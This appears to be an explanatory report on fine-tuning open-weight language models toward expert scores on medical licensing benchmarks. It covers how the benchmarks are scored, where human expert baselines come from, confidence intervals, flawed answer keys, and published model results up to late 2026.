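# Fine-tuning open language models to expert level on medical examinations

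## Open models, fine-tuning and medical examinations

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer sets by training the program on text. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and train it further.

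Researchers call such extra training fine-tuning. An early medical example is *MedAlpaca*, by Han, Adams and colleagues (2023), who trained Meta's LLaMA models on medical flashcards, forum answers and similar material and tested them on US licensing questions. Examination scores are still the usual measure of success. On the most common test, a pass is about 60%, and researchers usually quote 87% for human experts.

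### The examination and a sample question

Doctors who want to practise in the United States take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) in three Steps. Step 1 covers the sciences behind medicine, with an emphasis on the mechanisms of health, disease and treatment, according to USMLE's *Step 1 Exam Content*. It has 280 multiple-choice questions in an eight-hour day, and Step 2 CK, which tests clinical knowledge, has 316 in nine hours, according to USMLE's *Test Delivery Software Updates for Step 2 CK and Step 1* (2026). Step 3, the last exam before unsupervised practice, takes two days. USMLE's *Step 3 Exam Content* lists 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 or 14 computer simulations of patient cases. The share of correct answers needed to pass varies with the Step and the version of the exam, but USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts* puts it at roughly 60%.

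Researchers test language models on only the multiple-choice part of medical examinations, and they generally drop questions that need an image. The following case is invented but follows the usual pattern.

> A 58-year-old woman sees her doctor after four months of tiredness and tingling in both feet. She takes levothyroxine for autoimmune thyroid disease. She eats a varied diet and drinks no alcohol. Her tongue is smooth and red. She cannot feel a vibrating tuning fork on her toes, and she sways when she closes her eyes. Her haemoglobin is 9.1 g/dL (normal 12 to 16) and her average red-cell volume is 114 fL (normal 80 to 100). Which of the following is the most likely cause of her condition?
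>
> A. Too little folate in her diet
> B. Antibodies that block the absorption of vitamin B12
> C. Slow bleeding from the bowel
> D. Lead poisoning

The correct answer is B. The patient has anaemia with oversized red cells. Slow bleeding depletes iron, which tends to make red cells small, and lead poisoning does not usually enlarge them. That leaves a shortage of folate or vitamin B12, either of which can produce this blood result. Her numb feet and poor balance indicate B12, because a lack of it damages the nerves and spinal cord, while a lack of folate usually does not. Her thyroid disease also fits, since people with one autoimmune disease are more likely to have another. The diagnosis is pernicious anaemia, which is not named in the question.

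### How a language model answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Several methods can turn those probabilities into an answer to the case above.

A researcher can show the model the case with all four options and check which letter is most likely to come next. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) describes another method, which leaves the options out of the prompt and measures how probable the full text of each one is as a continuation of the question. This method averages over the tokens because a simple total would put long options at a disadvantage. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare questions, includes a similar method.

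The more natural approach is to let the model write a reply and have a second program find the letter in it. *CBVLM* (2025), a study of medical image classification, uses the letter in the written reply because earlier work had found that a model's most probable first token does not always match the answer it then writes.

A written reply can also include a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model produces before its final answer. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on the same questions with and without a request to reason first. On four-option licensing questions, GPT-4 rose from 78.6% to 82.6% with the request. Meerkat, a small medical model whose fine-tuning data included reasoning traces, rose from 64.2% to 68.9%. MedAlpaca, which was trained without such traces,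 scored slightly lower when asked to reason. A model's score therefore depends on how it is tested as well as on its weights, so any comparison before and after training has to use the same prompt and scoring method.

### How training changes a model

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of general text. When a prediction is poor, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the strengths of connections between simple processing units. This stage produces a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any particular task. To give the model more medical knowledge, a developer can continue pretraining on medical papers and guidelines.

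Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on pairs of prompts and desired answers. For example, the prompt could be the question about the woman with tingling feet, and the target could be the explanation given above, ending in "B". Training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the target more probable. The model predicts tokens as it does in pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Doctors could write the targets, but a stronger language model, known as the teacher, often generates them instead.

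Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers rather than on target text. A program gives each answer a numerical reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Multiple-choice questions suit RL well because the program needs only the answer key to score a response.

Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026), in *MedPsy*, used both methods to build small medical models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They generated about ten million synthetic training examples, with answers from a teacher of 235 billion parameters, and ran two rounds of SFT. They then ran two rounds of RL on examination questions, with 16 attempts at each question. A correct letter with reasoning earned 1 point, a correct letter without reasoning earned 0.5, and a wrong letter with reasoning earned 0.1, less a penalty for very long answers. The reward depends on whether reasoning is present,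 not whether it is sound. In the sample case, a muddled trace that ended in B would earn ten times as much as a careful one that ended in A.

Vitabile and colleagues built their 4-billion-parameter version from a Qwen3 model that its developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, had already trained to reason. Here, "starting model" means the general model before any medical training is added, whatever general training it has already had.

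### What "open" covers

Medical papers often use "open-source" for any model whose weights are available to download. Chen and colleagues, for instance, apply the term to Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. A more exact term is "open-weight". *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a full description of its architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. The definition does not require the training data. *The Open Source AI Definition*, from the Open Source Initiative, reserves "open source" for models that also come with the code used to train them and information about the training data.

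A fully open model has public training data and training code as well as public weights. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) classify several medical models as open-weight only, including Google's MedGemma and the earlier Meditron and BioMistral. They trained fully open general models such as Apertus and OLMo on a medical dataset that they also published. To their knowledge, the resulting models are the first fully open medical language models.

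Fully open models have performed somewhat worse than the best open-weight models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its fully open base model of 32 billion parameters scores a few points below them on multiple-choice tests. But with a fully open model, researchers can check the training data for contamination, which is the presence of test questions or close copies of them. *Instella* (2025), which introduces another fully open family, points out that contamination is hard to audit when the training data is undisclosed. Contamination is an obvious worry when examination questions are public.

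### Why hospitals want to run models themselves

The main reason to use open models is privacy. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) point out in *From Small to Large* that patient information generally cannot leave an institution's control, so clinical teams can often use only a system that runs on the hospital's own machines. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs the handling of this information. Han and colleagues made a similar case in 2023, when using the most capable models meant sending data to the companies that owned them.

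Open weights allow local use but do not guarantee it. Nananukul and Kejriwal accessed every model in their study through outside companies' servers. This is harmless with public examination questions, but doing the same with patient records would give up the privacy that local use provides.

Nananukul and Kejriwal argue that small open-weight models can run on equipment a hospital already owns and cost far less per query, which matters most for rural and community hospitals with little access to specialists. Vitabile and colleagues note that the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma needs tens of gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, whereas their own 4-billion-parameter model used less than 5 gigabytes in tests on laptops and smartphones.

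A hospital that holds a model's weights can also adapt the model to local needs, which vary. For example, when Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues asked four clinicians to review the instructions for generating their training questions, the panel narrowed a rule against "outdated" treatments because it could backfire in places with few resources. A downloaded model stays the same unless the hospital changes it, whereas companies may update the models on their servers without notice.

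Being able to inspect open models is only a limited reason to prefer them. A hospital that has the weights can test a model as much as it likes and see the probabilities behind each answer, but it may still miss false information that someone planted in the training data. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues argue that a comprehensive audit is impossible without access to that data and the training process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that publishing the weights also makes safeguards easier for users to remove, and that developers cannot recall a model after release.

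### Four sets of questions

Four datasets come up repeatedly in this field.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Size | Answer format | Part used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English part) | US licensing examination, real and mock questions | 12,723 | One of four options | Test set of 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate medical entrance examinations and mock tests | 193,155 | One of four options | Usually the validation set of 4,183, or a sample of it |
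| PubMedQA | Research papers with a question as the title | 1,000 with expert labels | Yes, no or maybe | Test set of 500 |
| MedBullets | Practice questions for Steps 2 and 3 | 308 | One of four or five options | All, or nearly all |

MedQA is the main benchmark. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, gathered its questions from freely accessible websites, with further sets from mainland China and Taiwan. They deleted one wrong option at random from each US question to leave four. The best system they tried answered 36.7% of the US questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. There is also a harder five-option version. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 74.2% on it and 78.6% on the four-option version. Chen and colleagues also report that the test set has 679 questions from Step 1 and 594 from Steps 2 and 3.

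The questions in MedMCQA are much shorter than those in MedQA, averaging about 13 tokens against about 117, and many ask for a single fact from one of 21 subjects. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, avoided dividing questions at random between training and testing, as MedQA does, because examinations tend to repeat questions and near-copies can end up in both sets. They trained on mock tests and kept two real examinations apart, using AIIMS PG as the test set and NEET PG as the validation set, which developers normally use for checks during development. The test answers are not public, so most researchers report the validation score. Pal and colleagues thought the AIIMS questions were harder, mainly because of their wider vocabulary. This is weak evidence, because the AIIMS set also has more questions and they are shorter on average.

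PubMedQA tests reading more than recall. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) took abstracts of biomedical papers, removed the conclusions, and asked whether the remaining text supports answering a research question with yes, no or maybe. One question is whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The rate was 16% with statins and 33% without, so the answer is yes. Answering yes to every question would score about 55%, a much higher baseline than on the other sets.

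Chen and colleagues collected the MedBullets questions from links that a study website posted on X between April 2022 and December 2023. None of the questions appear in MedQA, so the set is useful for testing models on newer material. The set is small enough that a single question moves the score by a third of a percentage point.

### Two separate questions

Testing whether a fine-tuned open model reaches the expert score requires only the finished model, the test and the human score. To determine whether fine-tuning raised the model to that level, researchers also need the starting model's score on the same questions under the same conditions.

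The results from Han and colleagues show how easily gains in medical knowledge can be confused with gains in following instructions. On 119 Step 1 practice questions, the LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters got 22% right, and MedAlpaca, a version fine-tuned for medicine, got 47%. The original LLaMA models often needed several prompts before they answered in the required form, while most of the fine-tuned models did so at the first attempt. Alpaca, a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow general instructions, without medical specialisation, got 32%. Perhaps ten of MedAlpaca's 25 extra points therefore had little to do with medicine, though with so few questions the split is rough.

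The problem is worse now that starting models are much stronger. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 91.9% on MedQA for Qwen 3.5 9B, a general open-weight model with no medical specialisation. A developer could fine-tune that model on medical data without improving it and still report a score above the expert mark.

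## Setting the target: what counts as expert level

Whether a model has reached expert level depends on whose score it is expected to match. Writers on medical examinations use at least four targets and often fail to distinguish them. From lowest to highest, these are the pass mark, the average candidate's score, the expert score (usually 87% on MedQA), and a perfect score, which one company's model reached in September 2026. A model that scores 65% and one that scores 90% can both count as "human level", depending on the target.

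### The pass mark

Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, give the human scores that later researchers repeat. They list pass marks of 60% for MedQA and 50% for MedMCQA, and expert scores of 87% for MedQA, 90% for MedMCQA and 78% for PubMedQA. Their table has no pass mark for PubMedQA, which is not an examination. But in the text they treat the 78% expert score as a pass mark, writing that Codex, an OpenAI model, reached the passing score on all three datasets, with 78.2% on PubMedQA.

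A score of 60% on four-option questions is a modest standard. Someone who knew 47% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would reach it on average. MedQA also pools questions from all three Steps, which candidates must pass separately, so a model that scores 60% overall could still fail one of them.

Some early models also passed only because they could answer each question many times, which candidates cannot do. Liévin and colleagues drew 100 answers to each MedQA question from Codex and took the most common one, which gave a score of 60.2%. With a single answer per question, Codex scored 56.2% and would have failed. The largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, would also have failed with single answers, at 57.4%, but taking the most common of 50 answers raised its score to 62.5%.

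### Where the expert scores come from

The three expert scores describe quite different people, and only one of them comes from a person answering the questions in the dataset.

| Dataset | Expert score | Whose score it is | What they answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 87% | Candidates at the 95th percentile in the US | The real licensing examination |
| MedMCQA | 90% | "Merit candidates" in India | The real entrance examinations |
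| PubMedQA | 78% | One medical student | The 500 test questions |

The 87% most likely comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, a large multiple-choice test covering many subjects. To compare their models with experts on the medical questions, the researchers estimated expert accuracy using the 95th-percentile score of real test-takers on the US medical licensing examination, which they put at around 87%.

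These candidates are mostly medical students and recent graduates, so 87% is the score of a very strong candidate rather than an experienced specialist. A cardiologist with twenty years in practice might well do worse on the basic science in Step 1, which many doctors rarely use.

The 87% figure may not fit MedQA well either. Unlike the real examination, MedQA has no images, which could make it harder, but it also offers fewer wrong options, which makes it easier. Liévin and colleagues use 87% for both MedQA and the medical questions in MMLU, although Codex scored about 13 points lower on MedQA. If people also find MedQA harder, a single figure cannot be right for both.

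The table by Liévin and colleagues does not include the average candidate's score, although this is perhaps the most natural meaning of "human level". Most candidates pass and few score above 87%, so the average presumably lies between 60% and 87%. Ranking a model among the real candidates for one examination, as researchers have done in Spain, avoids having to guess.

The 90% figure for MedMCQA has the weakest basis. Pal and colleagues state that "merit candidates" in the Indian entrance examinations score an average of 90%, but they give no source and do not say how high a candidate must rank to count as one. They later call this "the human performance of 90%", although it refers to scores on whole examinations, not on the filtered questions in the dataset. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that current models fall short of experts on MedMCQA because the best of the fourteen they tested scored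 83.8%. They may be right, but the 90% figure is not enough to establish this.

PubMedQA is the only one of the three with a documented human test. Jin and colleagues had two M.D. candidates label each question. The first read the whole abstract, and the second read it without the conclusion, which is the same text a model is given. If their answers matched, that became the correct answer; otherwise they discussed the question until they agreed, or dropped it. The 78% is the share of the 500 test questions on which the second candidate's original answer matched the final one. The first candidate, who could read the conclusion, scored 90.4%.

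Jin and colleagues call the 78% a lower bound, because a group of people usually does better than one person. But it could be too high, because the second student helped to set the answers and the pair removed questions they could not settle. An independent reader might agree with the key less often. "Expert" here means one medical student reading research abstracts.

The label becomes harder to question as later papers reuse the numbers. Nananukul and Kejriwal average all three scores, weighted by the number of questions, to get a human-expert reference of 86.5%. That figure combines the top 5% of American candidates, an undefined group of Indian candidates and one student.

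The 87% is still a usable target for MedQA if "expert" means a candidate near the top of the field. It is demanding, and it comes from real results on a closely related examination. The other two figures are too uncertain to support a claim of expert performance.

### How precise a single score is

A model's score would change a little if the test contained different questions of the same kind. Statisticians measure this uncertainty with the standard error. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions, it is

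√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions. The standard error of that score is √(0.919 × 0.081 / 1,273), or about 0.76 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 1.5 points in each direction. Nananukul and Kejriwal report an interval of 90.3% to 93.3%.

For a model to beat 87% convincingly, its whole interval should lie above 87%. That takes about 89%, or 1,132 correct answers, compared with 1,108 to reach 87%. Mistral Large 3, another open-weight model that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested, scored 88.8%, nearly two points above the expert score, but narrowly falls short of this standard because its interval runs from 86.9% to 90.4%.

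By the same reasoning, a model needs to score about 62.7% before its whole confidence interval is above the 60% pass mark. Llama 2 scored 62.5%, just below that threshold, even with 50 answers per question.

Smaller tests give wider intervals. On the 500 questions of PubMedQA, a model must score almost 82% for its whole interval to be above 78%. The best model in the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal scored 81.6%, with an interval of 78.0% to 84.8%, and they describe its advantage over the expert as marginal. Even that may overstate the advantage, because the student's 78% comes from the same 500 questions and has its own interval of about 74% to 81%.

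These intervals account for chance in which questions are on the test, but not for how a researcher runs it. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes Med-Gemini, a closed medical model from Google that could search the web while answering. Its MedQA score rose from 87.2% to 91.1% with added rounds of searching. The lower score only matches the expert figure, while the higher one is well above it. Candidates in the real examination cannot look anything up, so the lower score is the fairer comparison.

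A sensible working target for a fine-tuned open model is therefore about 89% on MedQA, with one answer per question and no searching. Checking whether a model meets this target means comparing its score with a fixed number. Measuring the gain from training requires a paired test, which compares two models question by question.

### Wrong and unanswerable questions

Some MedQA questions have no good answer, and some have the wrong answer in the key. Some are missing a figure or a table of laboratory results, and others may have been right when written but no longer match medical practice.

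To find out how common this is, the Google researchers had at least three US physicians check every question in the test set. They answered each question, judged the official answer and noted any missing information. The researchers then simulated many committees of three physicians and counted a question as flawed only when all three agreed. On average, 3.8% of the questions (about 48) lacked necessary information, 2.9% (about 37) probably had a wrong answer in the key, and 0.7% (about 9) had more than one correct answer.

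The result depends on how much agreement the researchers required. When they required only two of the three physicians to agree, they discarded up to 20.9% of the test. Doctors evidently disagree about many questions that have only one official answer.

A model that missed every question in the three unanimous groups could score at most about 92.6%. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 94.7% for two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, so these models must match the official answer on some of the flawed questions.

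Med-Gemini did the same. Its score rose only from 91.1% to 91.8% when the Google researchers removed the questions with missing information or wrong answers. The rise would have been several times larger if it had failed all of those questions, so the figures imply that it gave the official answer to roughly four in five of them.

Some of a model's success on flawed questions may have innocent explanations. A case may be clear enough without its missing X-ray, or the model can guess right. It may also have learned what question writers usually expect, even where a careful doctor would disagree. A more worrying possibility is contamination. A high score does not show which of these happened, but good medical judgement alone would not produce it where the answer key is wrong.

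Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for suspect questions by finding those that every model got wrong. Their twelve main models all missed 107 of the 3,076 questions in four datasets. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same answer instead of the one in the key.

One of these questions, from PubMedQA, is whether the Barthel index alone is an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The index scores how well a patient manages everyday activities such as eating and walking. The answer key lists "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". The answers to other PubMedQA questions in the group depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". In MedMCQA, some answer options contain typos that make them hard to understand.

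| Dataset | Questions | Missed by all twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 12 (0.9%) |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 48 (4.8%) |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 42 (8.4%) |
| MedBullets | 303 | 5 (1.7%) |

Agreement among models is weaker evidence than a physician's review, because the models were trained on much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not ask clinicians to settle the disputed answers. They used another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check the answer keys, and it classified 65 of the 107 as wrong, outdated or ambiguous.

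Jin and colleagues estimated that the error rate in PubMedQA's answer key could be as low as 1%, assuming that their two students made mistakes independently. Every model got the same 42 questions wrong, which suggests that the true rate may be several times higher.

MedQA shows the opposite pattern. The physicians found about 37 probable errors in its answer key, but there were only 12 questions that all twelve models got wrong. On most of the questions with a disputed key, at least one model gave the official answer. Looking for questions that every model misses will therefore overlook many of the errors.

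Bad questions matter less for ranking models than for comparing them with people. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed 125 doubtful questions, including some on which the leading models disagreed, and the ranking of the twelve models did not change. But the candidates' 87% comes from a real examination that included its figures and had an official answer key. They might score lower on MedQA because of its flawed questions.

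### What a perfect score can mean

*OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported on 8 September that Darwin, a closed model from OpenEvidence, had scored 100% on MedQA. OpenEvidence makes an AI search engine for doctors.

The meaning of the 100% depends on how OpenEvidence treated the flawed questions. If the company corrected the answer key or left them out, Darwin answered every question correctly on a cleaner version of MedQA. That would be impressive, but the score could not be compared with others in the field, which use all 1,273 questions and the original key.

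If OpenEvidence used the original test, Darwin also gave the official answer to every flawed question, which is hard to do through medical skill. Roughly 85 questions have missing information or a wrong official answer. A model with a 95% chance of matching the key on each of them, well above Med-Gemini's rate, would have about a 1 in 80 chance of matching all 85 (0.95^85), assuming the questions are independent. Where the key is wrong, the model would also have to choose an answer that three physicians rejected.

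The physicians may have been wrong about some of these questions. But a perfect score could reflect medical knowledge alone only if they were wrong about nearly all the supposed errors. Otherwise, the model more likely learned the official answers or became very good at predicting what question writers want.

Before Darwin, another OpenEvidence model had also answered every question on the licensing examination correctly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE*. The company's founder, Daniel Nadler, agreed at the time that such a score is not the best way to evaluate the system for clinical use, and presented the model as a study aid for future doctors.

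A score of 100% is a poor target when fine-tuning an open model. Above about 97%, a model can gain points on the original test only by matching answers that physicians think are wrong, and training it to do that makes it worse at medicine.

### A harder target

Once many models score above 90%, MedQA leaves little room to tell them apart. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from licensing questions and the examinations of 17 American medical specialties. It has 2,450 text questions for testing and a second part with images. Each text question has ten options, so random guessing scores about 10%.

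Zuo and colleagues started with 26,675 text questions and kept fewer than one in ten. To find the hard ones, they first used records of people's answers to calculate each question's Brier score. The score is the average squared difference between the share of people who chose each option and the correct result, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If 60% of people choose the right option out of four and 20% choose each of two others, the score is (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0) / 4, or 0.06. If 30% are right and the other 70% all choose the same wrong option, it is 0.245. A higher score means a harder question, especially one with a tempting wrong answer.

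They then tried the questions on eight AI models and removed every question that any of the weaker models answered correctly four times out of four. To make memorised answers less useful, they had language models reword the remaining questions and write new wrong options. Finally, licensed physicians reviewed every question, correcting most of the errors they found and deleting the worst cases.

The physicians' review is essential because selecting questions that models get wrong also tends to select questions with wrong answer keys. Zuo and colleagues deliberately kept questions that all eight models missed, and the 107 questions from Nananukul and Kejriwal show that many such questions have faulty keys. Some errors probably remain, so a score of 100% may be out of reach on this test too.

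Senior medical students and trainees scored 42.6% on the text questions. Zuo and colleagues selected the questions partly because people found them difficult, which helps explain why this score is so far below 87%. Although many of the questions come from specialist examinations, a model that scores above 42.6% has only outperformed students and trainees on unusually hard questions. This is a lower standard than matching a cardiologist on cardiology.

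A model needs to score about 44.6% on the 2,450 questions for its whole interval to lie above the human score. The 18 leading models that Zuo and colleagues first tested did poorly, especially on questions that require complex reasoning. Those results date from January 2025 and are a poor guide to how hard the test is now, because models have improved so much since then. The test's main advantage over MedQA for judging fine-tuning is that a starting model has more room to improve.

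## Choosing a model and measuring it before training

Developers can start from dozens of downloadable general models, whose scores on medical questions differ by more than most medical training has added to a model's score. The best open models of 2023 scored far below the expert level on MedQA, so medical fine-tuning looked like the way to close the gap. By September 2026, a general model with only 9 billion parameters scored above the expert level with no medical specialisation.

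### Medical models from 2022 to 2024

Open developers tried to match Google's results. The best fine-tuned model of 2022 scored 50.3% on MedQA, almost ten points below the passing score. Google's Med-PaLM reached 67.2% at the end of that year, and Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% in 2023, half a point below the expert score. Google kept the weights of both models private.

Medical training contributed little to Med-PaLM's passing score. Its starting model, Flan-PaLM, was a general model with 540 billion parameters that already scored 67.6% on the same test. The medical training was meant to improve long written answers to health questions, and it did not raise the examination score. Med-PaLM 2 was fine-tuned on medical data, but it also had a stronger starting model and a more elaborate way of combining several attempts at each question. Any of these three changes could account for part of the 19-point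 rise.

The open models of this period are outdated, but they show how developers measured progress. Meditron-70B (2023) followed MedAlpaca. A Swiss-led team built it by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 on about 48 billion tokens of medical papers and guidelines. It scored 70.2% on MedQA. The team also fine-tuned the original Llama 2 on the same examination questions, and Meditron beat that version by only about 3 points on average across several tests. Most of Meditron's score therefore came from Llama 2 and the fine-tuning on examination questions, not from the additional medical pretraining.

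Meerkat-7B (2024) was the first model of its size to pass. Its developers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on reasoning traces from medical textbooks, which raised its average score on six sets of examination questions by 22.3 points. When they applied the method to Llama 3 8B, a better starting model, the gain was 10.6 points, about half as much.

Me-LLaMA and UltraMedical (both 2024) also report scores for their starting models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The largest UltraMedical model scored about 86% on MedQA, level with Med-PaLM 2. OpenBioLLM-70B (2024), also built on Llama 3, was promoted mainly through a comparison with closed models. It averaged about 86% over nine datasets, higher than Med-PaLM 2, but scored about 78% on MedQA alone, slightly lower than Med-PaLM 2 with a simple prompt. Comparing it with Med-PaLM 2 doesn't show how well Llama 3 would have scored without the fine-tuning.

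### The scores of September 2026

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave fourteen models the same prompt and questions on 23 and 24 September 2026. Twelve are open-weight, and two of those, the MedGemma models, were trained on medical data.

Many of the larger models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. The memory such a model needs depends on its total number of parameters, and the computation per token depends on how many are active.

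| Model | Parameters in billions (active) | Released | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus (closed) | Undisclosed | June 2026 | 94.7% | 83.8% | 81.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | Undisclosed | July 2026 | 94.7% | 83.8% | 78.0% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 (49) | April 2026 | 94.4% | 82.4% | 76.0% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 (13) | April 2026 | 94.0% | 81.8% | 77.8% | 88.4% |
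| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 27 | May 2025 | 92.0% | 79.7% | 77.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 35 (3) | February 2026 | 91.9% | 77.3% | 80.6% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9 | March 2026 | 91.9% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 (5.1) | August 2025 | 90.6% | 75.5% | 78.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 (17) | April 2025 | 89.9% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 (41) | December 2025 | 88.8% | 80.8% | 77.4% | 82.2% |
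| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 4 | May 2025 | 85.5% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 (3.6) | August 2025 | 85.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 8 | December 2025 | 77.4% | 69.3% | 77.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | July 2024 | 67.5% | 58.4% | 77.8% | 57.4% |

Six of the ten general open-weight models meet the target of about 89% on MedQA. A developer who only wants an open model at expert level on this test can use one of the six without fine-tuning it.

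No model reaches 90% on MedMCQA, and the best open one scores 82.4%. The 90% figure has a weak basis, so it is hard to say how far these models are from real experts. Scores have risen more slowly on MedMCQA than on MedQA, and the best is about 10 points higher than GPT-4's in 2023. On PubMedQA the best score has hardly changed since 2023, and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model on the other three tests, beats DeepSeek V4 Pro. PubMedQA is therefore of little use for choosing a starting model.

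The choice of model matters most among small models. Qwen 3.5 9B scores 24.4 points more on MedQA than Llama 3.1 8B, a model of almost the same size. Most gains from medical training have been much smaller than that, though Meerkat's gain over Mistral 7B came close. Age explains only part of the difference between Qwen and Llama. Llama 3.1 is twenty months older, but Ministral 8B came out only three months before Qwen 3.5 9B and still scores 14.5 points less than it.

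Some of Qwen's advantage comes from writing more. It used about 5,700 tokens per question, counting the prompt and the reply, compared with about 1,900 for Ministral 8B. Those extra tokens would mean longer waits for a hospital running Qwen on its own machines.

Small models also score closer to large ones on MedQA than on MedMCQA or MedBullets. Qwen 3.5 9B is 2.5 points behind DeepSeek V4 Pro on MedQA, 8.3 behind on MedMCQA and 10.3 behind on MedBullets. A small model may be able to store fewer of the individual facts that MedMCQA tests. MedBullets is a small test, but a ten-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer choosing among small models should look at all three scores.

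### What a general model has already read

Even models without medical specialisation have been trained on a lot of medical text, because developers pretrain them on huge collections of web pages, books and papers that include medical encyclopaedia articles, research abstracts and revision sites for medical students. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If only 1% of those tokens were medical, that would be 360 billion, more than seven times as many as the Meditron team used to train Llama 2 further.

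Further training on medical text now adds less than it did, partly because more papers and guidelines may largely repeat what the model has already read. The model may also have seen the test questions, so a high score before this training doesn't prove that it can work through a new case.

Developers of general models now aim for medical performance too. Ant Group, the Chinese company behind Alipay, publishes open models under the name inclusionAI, including the general model *Ling-3.1-flash*. Its model card, or description page, lists a healthcare test among the model's strengths, alongside software engineering and office work. A "general" model is one that is not specialised in medicine, but its developer may still have trained it on medical tasks.

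A strong starting model also makes it harder to measure what fine-tuning does. A model that answered every sound MedQA question correctly and missed the roughly 85 flawed ones would score about 93.3%, only 1.4 points above Qwen 3.5 9B. Llama 3.1 8B has far more room to improve, but it would need another 21.5 points to reach the target. Qwen is the sensible choice for a hospital, but a researcher studying whether a training method works might learn more from Llama, or from Qwen on a harder test such as MedXpertQA.

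### LingSante and other new medical models

Ant released LingSante-3.1-flash, one of the newest open-weight medical models, in November 2026. According to inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-flash*, the model is built on Ling-3.1-flash and has 560 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active for each token. It can take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for a long set of patient records. Yicai's *蚂蚁百灵开源医疗健康模型 LingSante-3.1-flash* (2026) reports that Ant already uses the model in its health app, Afu.

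LingSante scored 94.50% on MedQA, according to Le Fil IA's *Ant Group publie LingSante-3.1-flash, un modèle MoE à poids ouverts* (2026), an AI-written news summary that takes its figures from the model card. That is 1,203 correct answers, compared with 1,202 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has no medical specialisation, in tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal. The two teams may have used different prompts, so the comparison is approximate, but it gives no sign that a medical model has an advantage on this test.

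Another model in the same summary scored 97.33%, answering 36 more questions correctly than LingSante. This lead is also hard to interpret, because it may come from MedQA's flawed questions.

LingSante did better on HealthBench Professional, one of a family of tests that grade free-text replies against criteria written by physicians. It scored 65.72, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 64.18 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.19. Yicai reports that LingSante ranks first among open models on the overall InclusionMed index, but on a set of diagnostic cases called InclusionMed-DxFiles it scored 56.09, far behind Google's closed model Gemini 4 Argon at 73.40.

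All these comparisons are with other companies' models. To show what the medical training added, Ant would need to compare LingSante with Ling-3.1-flash on the same questions. The two are the same size, so size wouldn't explain any difference in their scores. Ant had already advertised Ling-3.1-flash as strong on HealthBench Professional, so much of LingSante's lead there may come from Ling-3.1-flash.

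Few hospitals could run LingSante, because the recommended set-up needs eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. Ant also offers two smaller medical models, each with 124 billion parameters. inclusionAI's *Ling-3.0-flash-Sante* describes a text model with 5.1 billion active parameters. inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-air-VL* describes a model that also accepts images and can help with imaging reports and skin conditions. Ant describes both as research models, not medical devices. The much smaller MedPsy model, with 4 billion parameters, runs on a laptop.

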